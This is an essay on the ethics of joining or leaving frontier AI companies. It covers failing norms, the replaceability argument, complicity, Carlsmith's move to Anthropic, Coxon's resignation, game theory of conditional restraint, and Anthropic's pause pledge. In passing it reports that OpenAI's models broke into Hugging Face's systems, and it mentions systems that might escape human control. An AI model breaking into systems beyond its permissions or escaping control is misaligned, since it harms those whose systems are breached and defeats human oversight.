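The first formulation gives no clear answer about AI companies because the answer depends on what the general law would replace. If everyone supported only the least irresponsible company, its rivals would have no staff or money, which may be better than the present race. If the technology is too dangerous for anyone to build, it would be better still if everyone refused to support any AI company.

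The camp guard example comes from a Twitter poll, which asked whether people would take a job in a concentration camp if they expected to get away with being 90 per cent as brutal as the average guard. Alexander thinks that any norm against supporting AI companies is thoroughly broken, since the companies employ tens of thousands of people and have attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. He also thinks that supporters of the most responsible companies aren't defecting against another group that is holding back. He concludes that they are probably not violating a norm, but sees that the same reasoning would justify taking the job in the camp. He thinks that turning the job down would require acting as if everyone were going to follow the rule, but that principle would also require Ukraine to disarm.

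This reasoning seems to apply the second formulation instead of the third, which requires more than a broken norm. A man who turns down the camp job loses a wage, but the other guards are no threat to him, so he is not cooperating while an enemy defects against him. Read strictly, the third formulation therefore forbids the job but allows Ukraine its army. It would also forbid an army to a safe country that wanted one only to defend its weaker neighbours. If we extend the exception to cover protecting others, the guard can use it too, by saying that he is protecting the prisoners from a crueller man. Regan's theory has the same problem, since a guard who finds nobody to cooperate with must do whatever has the best results, which may mean taking the job.

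Korsgaard's theory separates these cases better. Ukraine's soldiers use force to resist people who are attacking their country. The guard does the wrongdoers' work for them and becomes a tool of evil, however gentle he tries to be. The soldiers and the guard differ in how they are related to the wrong, and we cannot discover that difference by counting how many others obey the norm. The two sides in the AI dispute disagree about complicity, specifically whether an engineer at the most careful company is more like the soldier or the guard.

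*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that whether someone breaks a bar can depend on what they believe, just as someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is not lying. An engineer who thinks her company is making the world safer might then break no bar, while a colleague who does the same work but thinks the opposite does break one. This may be a fair way to assign blame, but it also gives people whose salaries depend on the company a motive not to examine their beliefs too closely.

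### Deciding that a norm has failed

Alexander admits that he does not know how to define a functioning norm. He is sure that the several attempts to assassinate Donald Trump do not justify Republicans in doing the same, and that even a successful one would not. But some paranoid person will disagree, and Alexander can only appeal to common sense. His example suggests that it is better to look at how people respond to breaches than to count them. The norm is still working when the police arrest the attacker and his own side disowns him, but it is much weaker if people break it openly and nobody objects.

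Whether a norm survives also depends on how many breaches each party will tolerate before giving up on it. Suppose ten firms follow a norm and one breaks it. The most nervous of the other nine will abandon the norm after one breach, the next after two, the next after three, and so on. All ten end up breaking it, even though nine would have kept to it if the others had. If the most nervous firm had waited for a second breach, only the first firm would have broken the norm.

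Honest mistakes are likely to start this process too early. If each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that the norm has failed, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will do so that year. Once that developer acts, the others have a real breach to point to. Secrecy makes things worse, since a developer can always suspect a foreign laboratory of cheating.

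The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains why most philosophers who judge acts by their consequences still advise against calculating the consequences of each act separately. People often lack the information, getting it can take more effort than the decision is worth, and their biases affect the calculation. People might also stop trusting one another if they expected promises to be broken whenever that seemed to have better consequences, although philosophers disagree about this. All of these problems apply to a developer deciding whether its competitors' conduct has released it from a rule, and self-interest adds to them because the developer would profit from breaking the rule.

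Kugelberg and Stemplowska think that working out what people would owe under full compliance can help eliminate self-serving bias. Before looking at what its rivals are doing, a developer can ask what it would owe if everyone did their part. Another safeguard is Kant's publicity test, which Korsgaard describes as whether you could announce your maxim in advance without spoiling your own plan. While the norm still holds, a developer could publish what evidence would convince it that the norm had failed, and let someone with no stake in the outcome judge whether that evidence has appeared. If it is unwilling to do so, outsiders have reason to think that it wants to be able to use the norm's failure as an excuse when it needs one.

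### How large a loss excuses a breach

Suppose Alexander has 10 per cent fewer subscribers than he would if he exaggerated like his competitors. He thinks this loss is too small to justify joining them, but he cannot say how large a loss would be enough, and he doubts that misinformation would suddenly become permissible at some threshold. Hooker's rule about preventing disasters raises a similar question about how bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* examines whether this vagueness is a problem for the theory.

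Korsgaard warns against letting people break rules whenever the results of keeping them would be "very bad". This leaves everyone to decide for themselves how bad is bad enough, and if very bad results can justify a breach, it is hard to see why slightly bad ones cannot. She prefers to ask whether keeping the rule would defeat its purpose. On John Rawls's view, for example, inefficiency alone never justifies limiting liberty, but inefficiency severe enough to make people's liberties worthless might. This standard still takes judgement, but it rules out many losses as excuses, however large. A blogger who loses a tenth of his readers can still inform the rest, whereas a country that loses a war to an aggressor can no longer do anything for peace. By this standard, a developer's lost market share excuses a breach only if the loss would make the technology more dangerous.

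The standard also limits what a developer may do once it has an excuse. An invaded country may fight, but the invasion does not entitle it to massacre civilians or to keep fighting after the enemy offers a just peace. Likewise, a developer with good reason to keep up with a reckless rival has no reason to skip safety tests it could run without falling behind.

Alexander's remarks on political campaigning show what happens without such a limit. No working norm forbids mass politics, so campaigners for an AI pause can use it without breaking one. But they would also break no norm if they became as unscrupulous as the worst existing movement, which he thinks would be bad. He wonders whether the rule should be to do no worse than average, or no worse than one's direct opponents. Either rule could lower standards over time. If each side lets itself behave as badly as it believes the other does,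 and each thinks the other is slightly worse than it is, both will get steadily worse.

### Rules that bind whatever others do

Some rules do not depend on other people's conduct. Hooker and Fletcher point out that nobody thinks it becomes permissible to kill innocent people because others have started doing so. Alexander ends with the "Early Christian Strategy" of doing the right thing in every case, even if that means unilateral disarmament, and the early Christians did rather well.

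Rules without exceptions have real advantages. An interested party cannot escape them by claiming that the norm has failed, and others can rely on those who keep them. They also limit what people are responsible for. On Kant's view, as Korsgaard explains, someone who has acted as he should is not to blame for what others then do. The philosopher Bernard Williams complained that people who always pursue the best outcome can never say that some act is simply not the sort of thing they do. But Korsgaard also finds it grotesque to tell the murderer the truth and then say that one has done one's part. The victim suffers so that the truth-teller can have a clear conscience, just as the citizens of a disarmed country would suffer so that their government could have one.

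Whether a rule should have exceptions depends largely on why we have it. A prisoner's claim not to be beaten is just as strong when other guards beat people. But disarmament protects people only if enough countries take part, so a country has less reason to disarm when its neighbours refuse. People can hold back from dangerous technology for either kind of reason. A biologist who refuses to release an untested virus in a city does not need to know how many other biologists have refused. But if a laboratory pauses work that is harmless in itself, solely to calm a race, its reason to pause depends on whether its competitors respond.

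## "If I do not build it, someone else will"

Developers often cite their competitors to defend work that is dangerous in itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. If I do not build it, someone else will.
2. So if I refuse, the outcome will be no better, and it may be worse.
3. An act that makes nothing worse is not wrong.
4. So it is not wrong for me to build it.

If refusing would change nothing, the argument shows at most that building is permissible. Building starts to look like a duty if refusing would leave the work to someone more reckless, but the developer has to show both that someone else would build it and that they would do more damage.

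Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover thinks this argument is hard to answer, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences. He also notes that it would excuse working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody is always willing to take those jobs.

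Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much here. Glover, drawing on David Lyons, points out that the scientist can describe his act as taking a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take, and everyone in that position could do the same without adding to the number of weapons. If the scientist were forbidden to mention what other people will do, the problem of the disarmed country would return, so Glover looks instead for consequences that the scientist has left out.

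### Late and imperfect replacements

If one person refuses a well-paid job, someone else will nearly always take it, though perhaps later, and they may not do it as well. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, a slightly less efficient person would have saved nine, so by taking it she saves only one extra life a week. Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person refused, makes good jobs less valuable and harmful jobs less harmful than they look, but it rarely brings the harm down to zero.

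Suppose a weapons researcher would do 100 units of work a year. If she refuses the job, a replacement who is 90 per cent as effective starts six months later.

| Years since the job opened | Work done if she accepts | Work done if she refuses | Share of the work she prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45 | 55% |
| 2 | 200 | 135 | 33% |
| 5 | 500 | 405 | 19% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 855 | 15% |

Her refusal removes more than half of the first year's work, but that share falls toward 10 per cent over time, so "someone else will do it" is a worse excuse when the work that matters will be over soon. A task that would have taken her five years finishes about thirteen months late, but the whole project is delayed much less if her colleagues can manage without her part.

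Her refusal to work on a weapon may still matter even if her replacement is more zealous. Suppose she would have done 100 units of work a year, while he does 120 but starts six months later than she would have. He would match her total only three years after her start date. If the war the weapon is meant for ends two years after that date, the weapon will be less developed than if she had taken the job.

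Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement because one decision sets off a chain of replacements. If the man who takes the weapons job leaves another weapons laboratory, that laboratory now has a vacancy, and the field may still be one researcher short. If he leaves a hospital, the weapons work goes ahead and the hospital loses a chemist. The hospital might then hire the woman who refused the weapons job, in which case the two have swapped jobs.

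Where suitable people are scarce, the chain of replacements may soon end in a job that nobody fills. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours qualified its own earlier use of the replaceability argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It said that someone who fits a job well is probably not especially replaceable, and that concluding with confidence that a worker makes little difference requires a much more detailed analysis.

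The argument is awkward for some of the people who use it. If a star researcher says that a project needs her judgement to be safe, she cannot easily add that it would move just as fast without her. Both claims could be true if she worked only on safety, but they are hard to combine if she uses the same talent to make the technology more powerful.

Glover's scientist has other effects to consider. He could spend his time on useful research instead, whereas the next candidate may not care whether his work is useful. Accepting the job would make weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who know him. Refusing on principle may slightly improve the moral climate in science, and it would let him campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, he will have to deceive people constantly,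 and Glover doubts that he could keep this dishonesty out of the rest of his life. But Glover admits that these effects do not always favour refusal, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work might do best to accept.

Glover calls effects that feed on themselves spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and even fewer people buy it. Belief that a technology is inevitable can spread in a similar way. Two firms might both gladly stop, but build the technology anyway because each wrongly thinks the other wants to continue. Each is then right that someone else will build it, but only because both have accepted the argument. Carlsmith doubts that the AI race is merely a misunderstanding of this kind, because some developers' stated views suggest that they would continue even if everyone else agreed to stop.

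### Motives for believing it

The person judging whether someone else would do the work is often the one who would be paid to do it. Glover considers the objection that most people are too easily swayed by self-interest to use such arguments safely. One of his replies is that a morality can consistently require people to keep some of what it permits secret. Secrecy might be acceptable for someone who skips an election, but people put at risk by a dangerous technology need to be able to examine the developer's reasons.

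Workers and firms can check whether someone else would take their place. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a potential employer what it would do if it could not hire you. A firm can assess whether its rivals have the money, staff and equipment to build the technology, and how soon they could do it.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one. In a 1985 article quoted by the blogger Bruce Miller (2005), Rotblat wrote that he had convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to stop the Germans from using theirs. An extract from the same article, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History publishes as *Rotblat Account*, describes how he lost this reason for working on the bomb. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that its real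 purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, and he wondered why they stayed. The reason they gave him most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists had a social conscience, and that the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work.

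The rival bomb that had justified the project turned out not to exist, but nearly everyone kept working. Saving American lives was a serious reason to continue, but it was a new reason and needed its own defence. Someone who takes on dangerous work because of a rival would do well to decide at the start what news about the rival would make her leave, because by the time she hears it she will probably have found other reasons to stay.

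Security officials forbade Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His refusal therefore could not influence his colleagues in the way Glover describes. He had that influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed the nuclear danger. He also moved his research into medical physics, where he could be sure it would do good. Yet forty years after leaving Los Alamos, he could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

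### Taking part in a wrong that would happen anyway

Taking the job may still be wrong even if an equally good replacement would start on the same day. Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. He can get a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which he opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much they add to everyone's welfare, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connects this idea with integrity, which roughly means living by one's deepest commitments.

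MacAskill grants that integrity gives George a reason to refuse, but points out that other people may not have this reason, since someone who never formed a commitment against a kind of work does not betray one by doing it. A commitment can also rest on a mistake about how best to serve one's own ideals. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

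Even people who do not already disapprove of chemical weapons presumably have a reason not to make them. Complicity, which is responsibility for a wrong that comes from taking part in it, does not depend on a person's prior commitments. Christopher Kutz argued in 2000 that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part changed the result. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many airmen took part that hardly any of them individually made a difference.

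Gardner (2006), in *Complicity and causality*, denies that anyone can be complicit in a wrong without contributing to it causally. In his view, accomplices influence events through what the main wrongdoers do. This disagreement matters less to a weapons chemist than one might expect, because an act can cause harm without being necessary for it. A gunman who kills someone has caused a death even if a second gunman was ready to fire. Likewise, if George's results went into real weapons, he would have contributed to what those weapons did, even though another chemist would have produced similar results.

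Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a way to compare such contributions. As Reagle explains in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, they call a contribution "potentially essential" if the wrong would have depended on it in some of the ways that events might have gone. A back-up assassin makes such a contribution, because the first assassin might have failed. Reagle also gives their formula for how much an accomplice is to blame:

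blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

Here R is the accomplice's responsibility, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and knew what she was contributing to. B is how bad the main wrong is, C is how much she contributed and how directly, and S is how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows which excuses work. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and is not to blame. An engineer who regrets the whole project may have an S of zero, but she can still be to blame because of the first term. If someone else was ready to replace her, her contribution is less essential, so C is smaller but not zero.

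Ignorance is also a limited excuse. According to *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Causal Efficacy*, Lepora and Goodin hold that it is enough that someone should have believed she was contributing to a wrong. A researcher therefore can't escape blame by avoiding her employer's safety reports. In a later summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin add that people who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility for it. A scientist who helps plan and design a weapon looks more like one of these principals, while a cleaner at the same laboratory is at most an accomplice.

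All this assumes that building the technology means taking part in a wrong. A developer who thinks building it is right, given what others are doing, will reject that assumption. But the public may still object to bearing a risk it never accepted, and the fact that another firm would have imposed the same risk does not answer that objection.

### The price of clean hands

Glover replies that other people may suffer so that we can keep our hands clean. In another of Williams's cases, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty. Glover thinks that refusing for the sake of one's own integrity gives that integrity far too much weight. He compares this attitude to that of an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*.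 An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion, and other sinners grab hold of her. When she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, it breaks and she falls back in.

Glover suspects that we confuse judging people with judging what they do. We can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot and think that he made the wrong decision. Williams answers that Jim's horror at shooting expresses the thought that shooting would be wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to weigh against nineteen lives. Yet Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, as MacAskill notes. He objected mainly to treating the answer as obvious.

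George's refusal is easier to defend than Jim's. Jim knows that nineteen people will live if he shoots, whereas George can only guess how zealous his replacement would be, and he would have to spend years working on weapons to act on that guess. Gardner gives George another reason to concentrate on his own conduct, even if a wrong matters equally whoever commits it. People are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, so giving equal attention to both is often inefficient.

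Taking part was plainly right in some real cases. Oskar Schindler ran factories that supplied the Nazi army, deliberately ran them inefficiently, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill says that anyone who objects to a career because of the harm it involves has to explain why Schindler acted well. Lepora and Goodin can explain this because they hold that contributing to a wrong, though still wrong in itself, may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, as when aid workers supply a warlord because civilians would otherwise starve.

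If Lepora and Goodin are right, the replaceability argument needs an extra premise. Besides saying that the harm would have happened anyway, developers have to name some good that they can do only by taking part, and it has to be large enough to justify their part in the harm. Schindler, for example, could have pointed to the people he was saving.

MacAskill suggests testing such claims by asking what well-informed victims would want, although he would not apply this test to careers such as hit man or camp guard. He imagines an engineer who takes a job at a petrochemical company, causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, and gives much of her salary to good causes. He argues that well-informed victims of climate change would all want her to take the job. People threatened by a dangerous technology might also prefer a careful developer to a careless one. But many would probably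 prefer that neither went ahead, so a developer who appeals to their wishes should also help make that possible.

### Carlsmith joins Anthropic

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic decide what character and values its Claude models should have. In a public explanation of his decision, he put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try yet. He did not think the benefits of advanced AI currently justified the danger. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence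 was that someone else might build it instead, and even that could be a bad one, for instance if a developer just wanted to take part.

Carlsmith believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a company at the frontier can study the most advanced models, share evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support the right regulation. His case does not rest on the claim that Anthropic makes no difference. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he concedes that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would otherwise be doing, and that he is less sure of the answer than he would like. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good when that would badly damage its commercial success.

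But he thinks that taking the job could be right even if Anthropic does more harm than good. As a first approximation, he writes, a new employee strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, which is the main practical reason to avoid working for harmful ones. But one person's work may still do enough good to outweigh this. He is right that whether a company is harmful and whether someone does harm by joining it are different questions. Suppose a company does 100 units of harm a year, and a safety researcher who joins it prevents 3 units but adds 1 by making the company more effective. The company is still harmful, but it does 98 units of harm instead of 100 because she joined.

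Such numbers are harder to estimate fairly because replaceability applies to good work too. Suppose someone else would have taken the same job, prevented 2.5 units of harm instead of her 3, and added the same 1 unit. Then the researcher makes the world better by only half a unit. If she dismisses the harm because anyone in her job would have done it, but takes credit for all the good, she will believe she is preventing 3 units. A commentary on MacAskill's work published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes the temptation to feel wholly responsible for the good one does while sharing responsibility for the harm. Carlsmith thinks his background makes him especially suited to the work, and if he is right, that answers part of this worry.

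Carlsmith acknowledges that a good result would not by itself show that the job is permissible. On that question, he relies on a fairly strong intuition that some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies are acting rightly. Many people would share this intuition, but intuitions about people one knows and likes are not very strong evidence.

Carlsmith also worries that the job will distort his judgement, because his colleagues will influence him and he stands to gain from the company's success. A critic urged him to refuse shares in Anthropic, since someone who helps to judge whether its models are safe should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that they are not. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but planned to accept the shares for the time being. He cited the good he could do by donating money, as well as his own security, freedom and family. To limit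 the risk, he intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. Anthropic agreed to let him write freely in his own name, but it would have to approve anything specifically about his work there.

These precautions guard against the influence of money more than that of colleagues, which may be the larger problem. But Carlsmith published his main views before he joined, so outsiders can at least see whether they change and judge his reasons.

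He also worried that his move would make people trust Anthropic more than they should. He wrote partly to prevent this, listing disagreements with the company and saying he would not see it as his job to defend its conduct. He did not deny that his choice was some endorsement, since he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors. His explanation will help people who read it, but many others will know only that someone so worried about AI chose to work there.

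### Coxon leaves

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said both companies were "gambling with our lives", Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

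Coxon attributes a version of the replaceability argument to Anthropic in posts that the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He says the company's staff understand the risks but believe they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. Coxon replies that accepting the race on these terms should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better course, and that a private company should not be taking such a gamble. He urges other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that "it is happening anyway".

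Coxon thinks there may be better options. He was optimistic that American laboratories could agree on a slower pace, partly because OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that July, which made the danger more obvious. He thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, including "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

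In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic may be overestimating its rivals, as the Allies overestimated the German bomb project. But Germany had given up by the time Rotblat left, whereas Anthropic's competitors were still building when Coxon left.

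Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, but he still held shares in OpenAI. Those shares would presumably lose value if governments halted AI development, so he was arguing against his financial interest. This makes him more credible, though he could still be wrong.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger, who stayed at the company, added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

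Stanciuc presents the two men as drawing opposite conclusions from the same reasoning, but they also had different jobs. Coxon helped make models more capable, while Hubinger works on making them safe. Losing a pretraining researcher slows a company somewhat, whereas losing a safety researcher makes it less cautious. Coxon could therefore be right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even if they agree completely about the danger. But if safety work mainly helped the company release more powerful models sooner, Hubinger would also be adding to the race.

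Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon did not expect his resignation alone to slow the race, and presented it as another insider speaking out. Glover had this kind of side effect in mind, but thought that most people, unlike someone as famous as Bertrand Russell, attract too little attention for their example to matter much. Coxon was 27 and not well known, but his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. Rotblat, by contrast, could not even tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

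### When a whole company should stop

Carlsmith does not think his view of a wiser world implies that Anthropic should shut down alone. But he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race unilaterally and turn entirely to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. Because of commercial pressure and the company's momentum, he is less confident than he would like to be that it would do so.

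He does not say exactly what would show that the time had come. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague at Anthropic, gave a partial answer when an interviewer asked what he would do if he ran such a company. Speaking only for himself, he said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to. If it was unclear whether the AI was dangerous, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish. If the company publicly announced that it was stopping because its technology was unsafe, it might persuade governments to regulate or other companies to stop, or people might laugh at it and keep racing.

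Karnofsky's answer makes sense if the only purpose of stopping is to change what others do. But if the company would be wronging the people it puts at risk, it has a reason to stop even if no one else follows. It would still have to weigh that reason against any good it could do only by continuing. Its staff and investors would be making that judgement when they had the most to lose by stopping.

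## Promising restraint on condition that others restrain themselves

A developer that would gladly stop, but fears that its rivals would overtake it, can make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to restrain itself that binds only if specified others do the same. The developer gives up nothing while its rivals carry on, so the promise may be a sincere offer or just an easy way to look responsible. What it can achieve depends on what each side would want to do if it were sure that the other had stopped.

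### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs too. Both therefore inform, and both go to prison for longer than if both had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter who stays after his partner leaves catches nothing. But a hunter who is sure that his partner will stay will want to stay too, because his share of a stag is better than a hare.

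People often think of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries would both rather go slowly than both rush, but each rushes because it thinks its own AI would be safer and it wants to win if nobody causes a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks this view may overstate the problem's difficulty. If rushing might kill everyone, a country that expects its rival to wait can have a selfish reason to wait too. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that people everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. Similarly, there is no strong economic pressure to build a machine that its builders expect to destroy them. Grace grants that builders may be wrong about the danger, or may care more about scientific success than about harm that comes much later.

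In a prisoner's dilemma, holding back is a sacrifice even when everyone else holds back, so people need a strong conscience or an outside authority to keep them to it. In a stag hunt, such as the one Regan's Whiff and Poof faced, holding back is a sacrifice only if others race. A developer in a stag hunt can therefore excuse racing only by saying that it doubts the others will hold back, which is a poor excuse if it has made no effort to settle that doubt.

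### When restraint is the better bet

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. You think the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. To compare your options, suppose that a surviving world led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival is worth 0.5, a shared one is worth 0.8, and extinction is worth 0. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win.

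| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| You race | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.5 × 0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 |

If the rival holds back, you do better by holding back (0.72 against 0.50). If it races, you do better by racing (0.35 against 0.20). With p as the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

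0.72p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.50p + 0.35(1 − p)

Holding back is the better choice when p, the probability that the rival holds back, is greater than 0.15/0.37, or about 41 per cent. The threshold is below half because you gain 0.22 by holding back if the rival does too, and lose only 0.15 by holding back if the rival races. So you can rationally hold back even if you think the rival is slightly more likely to race than not.

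The result depends on how much each side dislikes sharing power. Joint restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared order, so if you value that order at less than about 0.56, you would rather race even against a rival that is certain to wait, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If you value it at less than about 0.39, you would rather both countries raced than both held back, so you will not want an agreement at all. Diplomats may therefore be able to change the game by, for instance, guaranteeing each country a share of the technology's benefits, even if nobody changes their mind about extinction.

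It also matters how much safer the slow path is. If going slowly only reduced the risk to 30 per cent, you would need to be 71 per cent confident that the rival would also go slowly, and if it left the risk above 37.5 per cent, you would be in a prisoner's dilemma again. But Carlsmith notes that two hurried projects may be more dangerous than one, because either could fail. Suppose that a race between both countries carried an 80 per cent risk of extinction, and that either country was equally likely to lead if people survived. Against a rival who races, racing would then be worth 0.15 and holding back 0.20, so both countries should go slowly whatever they expect of each other.

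If the rival thinks it is the safer of the two, and otherwise has the same values as you, it also needs 41 per cent confidence. If it agrees that you are safer, it needs only about 19 per cent, because it has less to gain by beating you. Two countries are therefore harder to reconcile when each thinks it is the safer one than when they agree on which is safer.

### Rivals who do not see the danger

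Carlsmith warns that an actor who thinks the risk is imaginary may race whatever others do. Suppose the rival has the same values as before but puts the chance of extinction at zero. It expects 1 from racing alone, 0.8 from joint restraint, 0.75 if both race and 0.5 if it alone holds back, so it will always race. It would still prefer joint restraint to a joint race by 0.05, but if it also counts the years of waiting for new medicines and profits, it may not want an agreement either.

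Assurances of good will won't sway a rival that isn't racing out of fear of you, and a promise to stop if it stops will never take effect. To change its behaviour, you would have to give it evidence of the danger, pay it, or penalise it.

Several rivals are harder to trust to hold back than one. If a single racer is enough to undo everyone's restraint, and five rivals decide independently, each must be about 84 per cent likely to hold back for the chance that all five do to reach 41 per cent. One sceptic can ruin the arrangement even if the other four are sincere.

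A government can, however, influence p as well as estimate it. Carlsmith argues that expectations in a stag hunt can be self-fulfilling, much like Glover's spirals, and that joint restraint becomes more likely if each country credibly shows that it is willing to do its part. A government that privately favours restraint therefore has a reason to say so early, before either side has built its plans around a race.

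### Unconditional, conditional and matching promises

An unconditional commitment is a promise to hold back no matter what others do. Between two countries in a stag hunt, it can be enough to make both wait, because a rival that is sure you will wait does best by waiting too. But if you have misjudged the rival, your payoff is 0.20 instead of 0.35. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival that believes your unconditional promise is only assured that it can race without competition.

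A developer that promises to stop only if others stop does not have to fall behind those who keep racing. But two developers can each make this promise and both keep racing forever without breaking it. In the same way, the owners of the three factories all discharged waste into the river without breaking their conditional rule. To prevent this, somebody has to name a date or an event at which everyone stops together.

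A matching commitment is a promise to do as much as others do, usually in small steps. A laboratory might delay one training run by a month and delay the next only if its competitors have done the same. Suppose a developer would lose 0.15 by completely trusting a competitor that races. If the parties divide their restraint into ten equal steps and the developer stops after the first betrayal, it loses only about 0.015. Matching takes time, though, and doesn't suit a dangerous step that can't be divided, such as running a system that might escape human control.

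A conditional or matching promise must also specify whose restraint it depends on. If it depends on every competitor's, the least willing competitor determines whether it takes effect. Sometimes it can safely depend on fewer competitors. For example, two laboratories well ahead of everyone else need only each other's promise, as long as their pause is shorter than their lead.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

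Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, matching levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of such policies with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that METR's first post about them included an escape clause. The clause allowed a developer to continue if it thought that other developers posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

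The second version of Anthropic's policy included a similar clause, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. The pledge was therefore close to unconditional, with an exception for emergencies.

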